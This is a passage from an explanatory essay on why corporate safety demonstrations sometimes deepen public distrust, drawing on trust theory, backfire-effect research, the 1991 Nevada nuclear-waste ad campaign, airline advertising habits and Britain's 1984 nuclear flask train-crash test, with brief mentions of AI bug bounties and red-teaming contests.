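# When corporate demonstrations of AI safety backfire and deepen public suspicion

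## What a safety demonstration is and when it counts as backfiring

Companies that sell a technology many people fear, such as nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food or artificial intelligence (AI), often try to show the public that the product is safe, or at least that they are careful with it. They crash-test it in front of cameras, invite outsiders to attack it, or announce that they are holding a version back. Any such public act is a safety demonstration. Companies usually hope it will gain them trust, and sometimes it does. Other times people come away more suspicious than before, which raises the question of whether the company or its product deserved the suspicion.

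### Three kinds of demonstration

In an open testing event, a company invites outsiders to try to make its product fail. Software companies do this continuously through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one that can now pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Other events are contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described one with $300,000 in prize money for people who can "jailbreak" models from leading AI companies, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Because Gray Swan runs the contest, it serves as a developer's own demonstration only if the developer enters its model and stands by the result.

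In a showcase demonstration, the company stages the event and the public watches. For example, a developer might have an employee ask its chatbot for bomb-making instructions on stage so that an audience can see it refuse. The audience would see a real refusal, but to a question the company had picked.

A safety announcement is a statement: a policy, a test report, a warning, or a decision to withhold a product. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a "security sprint" in which researchers from a partner firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defenses. The announcement quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for setting an example. The attackers are outsiders, much as in a bug bounty, but OpenAI chose them and the work is internal. The public receives a statement that testing will happen, and most readers cannot check how it goes.

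### Trust, and whether the company deserves it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks increased trust is the wrong measure of a demonstration's success. In the talk *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) rejected the common claim that society needs more trust, calling it "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff trusted him and were ruined. O'Neill argues that people need to trust only those who are trustworthy. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill's Gresham College lecture on auditing, adds that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, while badly placed trust can be quite valuable to people who dupe others.

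Trust is an attitude of the public, while trustworthiness is a fact about the company or its product. O'Neill breaks trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability, always in some particular matter. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a pollster who asks whether people trust AI companies needs to specify what the companies are being trusted to do. A developer might be very good at keeping hackers out of its servers but poor at reporting what its own tests found, so someone could consistently trust it on the first matter and not on the second.

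*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) tries to define exactly how distrust differs from a lack of trust. It starts from a "contract," meaning a stated or implied expectation of what an AI system will do. A person trusts the system if she believes it will fulfill the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. Distrust includes a belief that the system may not fulfill it, so someone who has never thought about a company neither trusts nor distrusts it.

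They then call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness is what causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would drop if someone secretly made the system worse. Their example is a polished screen design. Well-funded projects tend to have both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so a user who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right. But that trust is unwarranted, because sabotaging the model would change neither the interface nor the user's trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also distinguishes trust that only matches a system's trustworthiness from warranted trust, which must also be based on evidence.

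If a company could have given the same demonstration with a dangerous product, any trust the demonstration produces is unwarranted, even if the product happens to be safe.

Leaving the evidence aside for a moment, a change in trust and the true state of the product combine in four ways.

| | Trust rises | Trust falls |
|---|---|---|
| The product deserves trust | People come to rely on something safe | People turn away from something that would have served them well |
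| The product does not deserve trust | People expose themselves to a danger they had been avoiding | People avoid a danger |

A company focused on sales prefers the outcomes in the left-hand column, while the public benefits from those in the top left and bottom right. Their interests conflict in the bottom row, where a demonstration that "works" harms the public and one that "fails" does it some good.

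An honest company has to do more than publish information to help people judge it. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) records O'Neill's objection that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, follow or assess it. Even a candid technical report on a model's risks is open to this objection if it is long. O'Neill suggests that people can use a sign that the other party has made itself vulnerable. For example, she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back with no questions asked. Her trust is reasonable because the policy costs a shop little if its socks are good but would lose it money if they were bad, so offering the policy is evidence that the socks are good.

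### When a demonstration backfires

A demonstration backfires when it leaves trust or acceptance lower than they would have been without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish this, because other events can also change trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of people trust a company before a demonstration and 45% do afterwards. In the same week, a rival's product injured someone, and trust fell from 50% to 40% among otherwise similar people who never heard of the demonstration. The demonstration then kept trust five points higher than it would have been. A demonstration can also backfire when trust rises, if trust would have risen more without it.

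Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set this out formally. Each person *i* has an attitude they would express after favorable information, Y(pos), and one they would express after no information, Y(control). The effect of the information on that person is

τ = Y(pos) − Y(control),

and the person "backlashes" if τ is below zero. No one can observe both attitudes in the same person at the same moment, so experimenters assign people to groups at random and compare the averages. This makes the evidence lopsided. A negative average shows that at least some people moved the wrong way. A positive average does not show that nobody did, because a few people may have soured while most warmed. An experiment can therefore establish that a demonstration backfired, but no experiment can establish that it backfired for no one.

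People also mistake several other outcomes for backfire. The most common is probably no effect, where viewers trust the company as much as the comparison group does. The company has wasted its money but hasn't lost trust. In small studies, it is hard to distinguish no effect from a slight fall in trust.

Trust may also fall in only one group. If committed opponents of a technology trust it less after a demonstration and everyone else trusts it a little more, average trust can rise. It would then be accurate to say that the demonstration backfired among opponents, but misleading to say that it backfired without naming the group. Whether the gain in trust elsewhere is worth the loss depends on who is in the group. For example, a loss of trust among people who live beside an industrial plant matters more than their share of the population.

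Hostile coverage after a demonstration harms the company, but it does not by itself show that the demonstration backfired. Critics may use the occasion to write more articles and post more jokes than they did the week before, without anyone's opinion having changed. If the coverage later lowers trust among people who read it, that drop does count as backfiring.

Survey answers also change without any intervention. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked people how far they believed 21 false claims, corrected the claims for about half of them, and asked everyone again three weeks later. They did this twice, with 388 and then 532 people. No claim backfired more among people who had seen the correction than among those who had not. The claims that seemed to backfire tended to be the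 ones with unstable answers anyway (the correlation between backfire and reliability was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other). Without the uncorrected group, a researcher could easily have mistaken this instability for resentment of the correction.

That study belongs to a line of research on correcting false beliefs, which made the word "backfire" popular but also gives reason to use it cautiously. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 American undergraduates a mock news article about President George W. Bush's defense of the Iraq war. Some versions included a correction, the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22%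 without the correction and 13% with it. The correction therefore backfired only among conservatives, a very small group, and when the two researchers ran a simplified version the next year, it moved conservatives toward the accurate view.

Larger studies since then have mostly failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that triggered it. Guess and Coppock did not find it either in three experiments, one of which tested 2,122 people on gun control within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepted that later research had not borne out his own early finding and called such effects "extremely rare in practice".

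He thinks a less dramatic explanation fits better, which is that corrections have a small effect that fades. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, about as conclusive a demonstration as a politician can give, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once. By 2012 it had fallen back to where it started. If a company's safety demonstration raised trust only briefly in the same way, the company would have gained nothing lasting, but the demonstration would not have backfired.

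The research on corrections applies only partly to companies. These experiments mostly measured belief in a fact, and the correction usually came from a news report or the researchers. A safety demonstration comes from a party with money at stake, and it may also change what people think of that party. There are hints that the speaker matters. Nieman Lab described a preprint by Diego Reinero and colleagues which also found that backfire is uncommon overall, but that partisans were more likely to become entrenched in their beliefs when a member of the opposing political side did the fact-checking. Suspicion can also spread beyond its target. The review *From emergence to amplification* cites work by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people warier of both true and false information. This research is a good reason to ask for a comparison group before believing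 any claim of backfire, but it does not show that companies' demonstrations can't backfire.

### How far a demonstration should move belief

The public is sometimes wrong to lose trust, but not always. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps tell these cases apart. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the product were safe with how likely it would be if the product were unsafe. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

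Imagine 200 products, 100 of them safe and 100 unsafe. Someone who knows nothing else about one of these products should give it a 50% chance of being safe. Now each company runs a test that it has chosen itself, and 98 of the safe products pass, but so do 90 of the unsafe ones. A product that passes is one of 188, of which 98 are safe. In symbols:

P(safe | pass) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

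Passing the test raised belief from 50% to 52%. The same calculation gives very different results for a harder test and for a reassuring advertising campaign. In the campaign's row, "safe" means the company has no safety problem and "unsafe" means it has one.

| What the public sees | Chance of seeing it if safe | Chance of seeing it if unsafe | Belief in safety afterwards | Belief if the opposite happens |
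|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on a test the company chose | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% (a fail) |
| A pass on a hard test | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% (a fail) |
| A reassurance campaign | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% (no campaign) |

A company can't fairly complain if the public is indifferent to its pass on an easy test, because that pass should raise belief in the product's safety by only about two percentage points. The easy test still has some value, because a fail would be bad news if anyone outside the company heard about it. But even bad products rarely fail such a test. Passing the hard test raises belief much more because an unsafe product would probably have failed it. Jacovi and Miller describe the ideal test similarly: it supports warranted trust to the extent that a system can pass it only by being able to do what people rely on it to do.

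In this example, firms run a campaign advertising their safety 30% of the time when there is no problem and 60% of the time when there is one, perhaps because a firm facing more complaints has more reason to advertise. A listener who knows this should lower her estimate that there is no problem from 50% to 33% when she hears the campaign, even if every sentence in it is true, because the company's decision to advertise is itself evidence of a problem. The campaign has then backfired by the definition above. The listener has reasoned correctly, but if this particular company's product is in fact safe, the company has lost trust it deserved.

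The result depends on what the listener believes about when companies speak up. It does not require a general bias against companies, such as the psychologist Paul Slovic's "asymmetry principle", that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Someone who thinks that confident firms advertise and troubled ones stay quiet might swap the two figures, and the same campaign would then raise her belief from 50% to 67%. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same advertisement and end up further apart in their beliefs, a possibility that Guess and Coppock also note in the Bayesian model. If a law made every firm run the same campaign every year, the campaign would not help listeners judge any particular firm, and belief would stay at 50%. The formula can justify some loss of trust, but on the original figures a listener whose belief fell from 50% to 10% would be overreacting.

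## The view that reassurance from a distrusted industry lowers trust

Paul Slovic and his colleagues at Decision Research, a research firm in Eugene, Oregon, made the best-known case that an industry people distrust cannot reassure them and may harm itself by trying. They developed it around 1990 while studying a dispute over nuclear waste in Nevada. The case rests partly on a general claim about how people gain and lose trust, and partly on an advertising campaign that failed badly.

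### Why trust is easier to lose than to win

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gave four reasons for his asymmetry principle. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a cover-up happens on a particular day and gets reported, while another day of safe operation at a nuclear plant does not. Even when people notice both, they give the bad events more weight. People also find bad news more credible. For example, they tend to doubt that animal tests can predict a chemical's effects on humans, but they doubt it much less when a test finds that the chemical causes cancer. Finally, distrust sustains itself, because someone who distrusts a company avoids the dealings with it that might change her mind, and interprets its later actions in light of that distrust.

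Slovic checked the claim about weight with 103 students, who read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear plant. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and rated how strongly from 1 to 7. They judged each item as though it were the only news they had heard, according to Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the archived record of the study. Half of the students gave a 6 or 7 to the news that people near the plant were in worse health than average, but only 18.3% did so for the news that they were in better health than average.

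The piece of good news that did best by far was a board of local citizens with the legal power to shut the plant down, which 38.4% of the students rated a 6 or 7. The other good news was information about the plant, whereas the board would give the plant's neighbors power over it. As with the refunds at O'Neill's sock shop, a company with a bad product would be reluctant to offer such a board. Slovic's study is discouraging about good news in general, but it suggests that a distrusted company can gain some trust by giving up control.

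The students were predicting their own reactions to a hypothetical plant, and people are not always good at that. The paired items were also less well matched than they look. Poor health near a nuclear plant suggests a leak, but good health suggests very little, because nobody expects a well-run reactor to improve its neighbors' health. A sensible reader would react more strongly to the item about poor health even if she had no tendency to dwell on bad news.

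The same reasoning extends to accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-run plant has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an accident and a badly run plant has a 90% chance. A neighbor who thinks the two equally likely should be 52% confident that her plant is well run after one clean year, but only 9% confident after a year with an accident. She would then need about 24 clean years in a row to get back to 50%. Her trust falls much faster than it rises, even though she has made no mistake in her reasoning. Slovic would probably have agreed, because he argued that conflicts over risk do not come from public ignorance or irrationality.

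Later researchers asked how much of the asymmetry comes from what people already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on news about the nuclear power and food industries. Both the type of news and people's earlier trust in the industry affected how much they trusted it afterwards. In the nuclear survey, people who already distrusted the industry judged good news to be less positive than other people did, and found bad news more informative than good news.

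Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, separated the two explanations more directly. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food and, like Slovic, found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But British opinion leaned against GM food at the time, so the average might have come out that way simply because bad news matched what most people expected. When they divided people by attitude, those with clear views for or against mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad events still affected trust more. Prior attitudes therefore explain a good part of the asymmetry, but probably not all of it, and the rest affects the undecided people whom a company most wants to persuade. The psychologists Mathew White and Richard Eiser added in 2005 that the size of the asymmetry also depends on how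 specific the information is and how dangerous the hazard is.

Even in its strongest form, though, the asymmetry principle predicts only that good news will add little to trust, not that reassurance will lower it. For trust to fall, people have to take the reassurance as bad news. They might do so if they think companies advertise their safety mostly when they have a problem, or if the campaign itself turns out to involve some deceit. The best evidence Slovic's group had that people react this way came from Nevada.

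### Nevada before the advertisements

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a barren ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site the government would study for burying the country's high-level nuclear waste. The Department of Energy, which ran the project, had a poor reputation for handling waste. The Council of State Governments' *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions* (1994) gives some of the reasons. In 1973 a storage tank at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington state, leaked 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid over 51 days. Workers had collected readings that showed something was wrong, but the person responsible for interpreting them left them unread on a desk for six weeks. In 1989 the FBI raided the department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver over allegations that its operators had illegally stored and burned waste.

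*Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991) reports a survey conducted before the industry started advertising. Interviewers asked 3,334 people in Nevada, California, Phoenix and the country at large what came to mind when they heard the words "underground nuclear waste repository". Of the 10,000 answers, "dangerous" accounted for 539 and "safe" for 37, and almost nobody mentioned electricity.

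Nevadans who had less trust in the Department of Energy were also more likely to say they would vote against a repository. Some 85% to 90% of those who doubted that the department would promptly disclose accidents said they would vote against it, compared with 65.1% of those who somewhat trusted the department to do so and 33.3% of the few who strongly trusted it. Slovic and colleagues took this as a sign that the dispute was more about trust than engineering. The figures fit that reading, but they would look much the same if people who opposed the project for some other reason had come to distrust the agency in charge of it.

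Opposition was still growing. *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey* (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic, 1991) polled 500 residents that spring, and 80.2% said they would vote against the repository, up from 69.4% in 1989. In the same survey, 90.2% agreed that Nevadans should have the final say, which federal law did not give them.

### The Nevada Initiative

The nuclear industry needed somewhere to put its waste and was already paying for the repository through fees. In 1991 one of its trade groups, the American Nuclear Energy Council, set out to change Nevadans' minds about the repository. The fullest account is Stauber and Rampton's *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (1995), although both were critics of the public relations business and had little sympathy for the council. The campaign's designers included an adviser to the governor and consultants with connections in both parties. They hired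 Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster, to narrate a series of television advertisements that began airing that autumn.

In one of them, a train rammed a truck and trailer carrying a waste cask at high speed, to show that the cask would survive. (Britain's state electricity company had staged a similar crash before an audience in 1984.) In others, Department of Energy scientists explained that nuclear waste could not explode, or the narrator assured viewers that living near a nuclear plant would not give them cancer.

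The train was a showcase demonstration, with the obvious weakness that its sponsor had chosen both the collision and the footage. It did address a common worry, since 77.4% of Nevadans in the earlier survey had agreed that road and rail accidents would happen on the way to the site. But a cask surviving a crash does not show whether the department would tell the public about a leak, or why Nevada should take waste that other states did not want.

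A utility executive then leaked confidential papers setting out the plans to an anti-nuclear group in Washington. The activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News printed extracts in late November, in *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991). One was a letter from the president of Florida Power asking other utilities to help pay for a three-year, $8.7 million effort to move Nevadans from opposition to "at least neutrality". Another was a 22-page proposal written in the language of a military invasion. It described a "political beachhead" in Nevada and a "scientific truth squad", and promised that the advertisements would give "air cover" to politicians who wanted to discuss what the state might get in return for taking the waste.

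The papers were especially awkward for Ed Davis, the council's vice-president, who had told a state commission in televised testimony that the advertisements were strictly meant "to inform and educate the public". Newspapers and television stations reported his testimony alongside the leaked plans, which included hiring local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues. State officials attacked the campaign for weeks. One of Nevada's senators demanded that the Secretary of Energy explain his department's part in it, and the governor wrote to other governors to question whether utilities should spend their customers' money this way.

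Two Las Vegas disk jockeys parodied each new advertisement with a character called "Ron Ditto", who introduced himself as a formerly respected sportscaster in need of money. A car dealer put the pair in a commercial as a two-headed mutant, "Yucca Mountain Man". The restaurant drove a tomato into a cement wall, hit it with a train and dropped it from a tower to prove the quality of its salad bar. The council eventually abandoned the campaign.

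Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada initiative*, called the campaign a "fiasco" and blamed three things: the managers had misunderstood what the controversy was about, they had been caught covertly trying to manipulate opinion, and, most importantly, the public did not trust them enough to believe what they said about risk. Only the lack of trust is a reason to expect any reassurance from a distrusted industry to fail. An honest campaign that took residents' complaints seriously would have avoided the other two problems.

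### How far opinion moved

Pollsters questioned more than 500 Nevadans between October 25 and November 7, 1991, a few weeks after the advertisements began. According to Stauber and Rampton, 72.4% of residents had seen them. Fewer than 15% of those viewers said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, while 32% said the advertisements had made them less supportive. Almost half (48.5%) said they did not believe what they had seen.

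This poll appears to have been conducted by Decision Research, Slovic's own firm, and not by pollsters working for the industry, as Stauber and Rampton say. Both the Reno Gazette-Journal, reporting at the time, and the Council of State Governments name Decision Research as the pollster, and opponents of the repository held news conferences to announce the results. The firm also did survey work for the state agency that oversaw the project on Nevada's behalf. The finding that the advertisements had failed was therefore not an admission by the industry, but the firm's connections are no reason to think that the numbers are wrong.

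The more famous figures come from *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992), a telephone survey of 701 people in the Las Vegas area conducted in the last days of June 1992 and on July 1. About 65% had seen or heard the advertisements. Only 3.3% said the advertisements had increased their trust in the government to build a repository, while almost 41% said they had less trust than before. Mushkatel and Pijawka also report that 60% said their trust had not changed. The three figures total about 104%, so at least one must be slightly off, but the gap between 3% and 41% is far too large for that to matter much.

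A bigger problem is that the respondents were reacting to more than the advertisements. By the summer of 1992, Las Vegas had also seen the leaked papers, the parodies and months of criticism by state officials. On June 29, while the interviews were under way, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain, and 428 of the 701 people answered after it. The 41% therefore reflects how people felt about the whole affair, and perhaps some alarm about the earthquake. The autumn poll, which found viewers reacting badly to the train and the scientists, is a better guide to the advertisements themselves because, by Stauber and Rampton's account, it came some weeks before the leak.

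Both polls relied on people to report their own change of mind, and neither compared them with similar people who had not seen the campaign. Someone who has always opposed the repository could easily say the advertisements made her less supportive because they irritated her, even if her opinion of the repository has not changed. A vote is a simpler way to find out whether opinions have changed.

| When | Who answered | Against the repository | For it |
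|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 500 Nevadans | 69.4% | 14.4% |
| October 1990 | 379 Nevadans | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| March–April 1991 | 500 Nevadans | 80.2% | 15.4% |
| October–November 1991, during the advertisements | More than 500 Nevadans | 73.8% | 19% |
| June–July 1992 | 701 people in the Las Vegas area | 74.1% | 16.3% |
| Reported in May 1994 | Nevadans | 69% | Not reported |

The pollsters of 1991 described the 73.8% opposition as almost the same as before the campaign, and it was about six points lower than in the spring survey by Flynn and colleagues. The advertisements can't safely be credited with this drop, because the spring result may have been high by chance, the questions were not always the same, and people in and around Las Vegas had been somewhat less hostile than other Nevadans all along. But opposition clearly did not rise, so there is no sign that the Nevada Initiative made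 people less willing to accept the repository. The campaign seems to have had no effect on acceptance, despite costing a great deal of money.

A backfire in trust is more plausible. In the spring of 1991, 64% of Nevadans did not trust the Department of Energy to disclose serious problems at Yucca Mountain. In the later state-commissioned poll, reported by WISE News Communique (1994), 71% did not. This seven-point rise in distrust, on nearly the same question, is consistent with the campaign having damaged the department's reputation. But distrust had been 75% in 1989, before any advertising, and much besides advertising happened in those years. The same 1994 report said the advertisements had made almost 30% of respondents less supportive and 10% more supportive, so the unfavorable view of the campaign, at least, lasted.

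Mushkatel and Pijawka's survey of Las Vegas residents also offers some evidence on the asymmetry principle itself. Asked about new information from a neutral source, 56% said they would be very or somewhat likely to change their view if it told them the risks were greater than they thought, and 46% if it told them the risks were smaller. This asymmetry is milder than the one Slovic's students showed. For new information from the Department of Energy, the figure was 33%. Most respondents therefore expected to ignore the department, which is different from expecting its statements to move them the opposite way.

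When Nevada residents were asked what would restore their trust, about a quarter said that nothing could, and 19% said that the department should be honest about the risks. Better access to the department's information and decisions would improve trust substantially for 28%, and more public or state control over the project would do so for 21%. Sharing control therefore seems to help, but it did not stand out in Nevada in the way that the students' enthusiasm for a citizens' board might suggest. This may be because residents were asked about "influence and control", while the students' board could actually close the plant.

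The nuclear industry's own researcher reported better results elsewhere. In *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective*, Bisconti (2021) describes her work for the U.S. Council for Energy Awareness, which ran national advertisements for nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Members of a consumer panel answered questions about nuclear energy before and after a period of advertising. They then opened a sealed envelope containing pictures of the advertisements and said which they remembered. Bisconti compared the change in attitude among people who remembered some of the advertisements with the change among those who remembered none, and treated the difference as the campaign's effect. She estimated that $6.2 million of advertising in 1992 made about 8.1 million Americans more favorable to nuclear energy, at about 76 cents per person.

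This is a better design than asking people whether an advertisement changed their minds, because it measures their attitudes twice and has a comparison group. But the comparison group was not random, and people who were warming to nuclear power for some other reason may have paid more attention to its advertisements and so remembered them. Bisconti also worked for the industry, just as Decision Research worked for the state that was fighting it. Even if her estimate is much too generous, it weakens the claim that reassurance from the nuclear industry always lowers trust. The national audience was hearing about electricity, while Nevadans were hearing why they should accept a waste site that most of them had already rejected. In Las Vegas, 56% of respondents thought the government had chosen the site unfairly.

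The industry deserved to lose trust in its honesty in Nevada. Davis had described the campaign as education when his own organization's plans described something else, and anyone who learned this had good reason to discount what the council said next. But the leak contained no evidence about the strength of the waste casks, so residents had no grounds to conclude from it that the casks were weak. The Department of Energy's case is harder to judge because the department was blamed for the industry's advertising as well as for its own record. A task force set up by the Secretary of Energy concluded, after two years of meetings and hearings, that distrust of the department was "not irrational". The department's record at Hanford and Rocky Flats would have justified that conclusion even without the advertisements.

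### The airlines' rule

Airlines learned to leave safety out of their advertising altogether. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) traces this habit to the 1930s. According to the historian Richard Popp, carriers were already avoiding advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. In the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am departed from this practice and ran a campaign promoting its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after that.

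Gioino, an editor at Fortune, thinks that AI companies should take the hint, and Anthropic most of all. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and presents itself as the developer most committed to safety, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns of the dangers of AI. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house and went on to rows of tombstones, as a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, said he had taken it for satire. Gioino argues that engineers and corporate buyers see diligence in this sort of thing, but that the general public mostly remembers the danger. (Amodei blames the public's distrust on benefits that the industry has promised and not yet delivered.)

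This mechanism differs from Slovic's. People in Nevada did not believe the reassurance they heard, whereas Gioino worries that people will believe Anthropic, or at least come away thinking about the danger it mentioned. Either reaction could lower trust, but the remedies differ. A company that people disbelieve needs better evidence or a more credible messenger, while one that keeps reminding them of danger could change the subject.

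Changing the subject works best if the audience is not already thinking about danger. Most airline passengers would rather not think about it, and an advertisement showing a mountain might needlessly make them uneasy. Nevadans had been thinking about nuclear accidents for years before the train hit the cask. AI looks more like the Nevada case. Gioino herself cites a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, and they would not forget their doubts if a company stopped talking about safety.

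The airlines' experience is also weak evidence about advertising. Their rule is a trade custom, and nobody seems to have compared ticket sales with and without it. The Lockerbie bombing gave Pan Am's passengers a much stronger reason to stay away than the wording of an old campaign did. The case does suggest that a company that promises safety stands to lose more trust when something goes wrong.

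Airlines can keep quiet about safety because other people vouch for them. Governments certify aircraft, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and passengers know that millions of others land safely every day. The makers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, have no outside evidence of safety that is as well established. If they also kept quiet, they might well sell more, and their customers would worry less without having learned whether the worry was justified.

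## The view that a hard test held in public earns trust

A company in a feared industry that lacks the outside evidence of safety that airlines have could try to supply its own by putting its product through a hard public test. People who favor this approach can accept most of what Slovic's group said about reassurance. They argue that a distrusted company fails when it asks people to take its word, and that people need much less trust in the company to believe the results of a good test.

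### Why a test can persuade people who distrust the tester

The argument relies on what economists call signaling. A company usually knows more about its product than the public does, and it can say that the product is safe whether or not this is true. A public test is riskier for a company with a bad product. Suppose a company gains B in reputation if its product passes and loses L if it fails. If the product has a probability p of passing, then holding the test is worth

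pB − (1 − p)L

to the company. With invented figures, let B be 1 and L be 10, since a public failure would probably do far more harm than a pass does good. A company whose product would pass 98% of the time can expect to gain 0.78 from the test, while one whose product would pass only 60% of the time can expect to lose 3.4. Only the first company should go ahead, so its willingness to hold the test is some evidence of safety before anyone has seen the result. Slovic's asymmetry principle actually helps here. The more harshly people punish a failure, the more a company reveals by risking one.

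The reasoning depends on four conditions.

1. Outsiders can observe the test. If the company can hide a failure, L drops to zero, and even a company with a bad product may as well run the test and publicize any pass.
2. The test could fail. A company that scripts or edits the outcome is not risking anything.
3. An unsafe product would probably fail. A coin toss can go wrong too, but it would fail good and bad products equally often.
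4. The test covers the failure people fear. Someone who worries that an electric car will catch fire learns nothing from watching it brake.

The argument also assumes that the company knows how good its product is. An overconfident company might volunteer a dangerous product for a test. Its willingness would then be little evidence of safety, and only the result would count.

### Operation Smash Hit

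The most famous test of this kind took place in the English countryside in 1984. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) ran almost all the nuclear power stations in England and Wales. It sent their spent fuel by rail to the Sellafield reprocessing works in Cumbria, in heavy steel containers called flasks. The trains passed close to people's homes, and campaigners used this fact against the Board. John Baker, a Board member, later described its replies as long-winded scientific rejoinders that nobody noticed or could understand.

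One complaint was that the Board tested only models. Under international rules, a flask design had to survive a nine-meter drop onto an unyielding target, a shorter fall onto a steel bar, and half an hour in an 800°C fire, but a company could show this with scale models and calculations. In 1976, a royal commission had expressed surprise at the reliance on models. A flask that falls nine meters lands at about 30 mph. Another complaint, according to Blythe, Hart and colleagues in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, was that real accidents could involve much higher speeds than the standard tests.

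In March 1984 the Board dropped a full-size flask in public, and the flask passed by a large margin, but this did not end the argument. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, a minister cited the drop the following month to reassure MPs after a train had hit a motorist at less than 5 mph. The MP Clement Freud asked him in response to accept that any movement of nuclear waste had its dangers. *Britain Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH* (Learn) quotes Andrew McLean, head curator of the National Railway Museum, as saying that people "still didn't believe this was safe", and presents the train crash as the Board's next attempt to convince them. That account doesn't quite fit the dates in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007), which reports that the Board began discussing the crash with the railway in January 1983,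 fourteen months before the drop. The Board apparently expected all along that people would want to see something more like a real accident.

On July 17, 1984, at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, a 48-tonne flask lay across a test track on an overturned wagon, as if the wagon had derailed. Engineers had angled it so that the train would hit the joint between the lid and the body, the flask's weakest point. Steel bars stood in for the fuel, and the water inside was at a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, far higher than in normal service. About 2,000 people watched from grandstands, and television showed the event live. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* (1984) describes a carnival atmosphere, with sunshine, music and marquees. Protesters got through the fence and unfurled a banner, delaying the crash by about nine minutes. Then a driverless 140-tonne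 locomotive, pulling three carriages, hit the flask at 100 mph.

The impact wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask about 55 meters. The flask had a gouge in its lid but had lost only 0.29 psi of its 100 psi of pressure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Tso and colleagues point out that the pressure gauge could barely measure a change that small. If the loss was real, about half a liter of water had escaped. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, saying on camera that people who still doubted were "not going to be convinced by anything".

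In *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure for its guests, the Central Electricity Generating Board described the crash as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" but a dramatic demonstration of its confidence in its flasks. The Board explained that MPs, trade unionists and local councillors had been concerned that people did not understand its case. The crash cost £1.6 million and was part of a four-year program of tests that cost £4 million. (Baker later gave £4 million as the cost of the crash alone.) In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether £1.6 million had been a sensible use of public money at a time of high unemployment, and the government replied that it had (Hansard, 1984).

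### How hard the test was

The crash did well on the first condition. Millions of people saw the train hit the flask, and guests could walk around the wreckage afterwards. A small leak would not have been visible, so spectators had to rely on the Board's team for the pressure reading, but the Board could hardly have hidden a flask that had split open.

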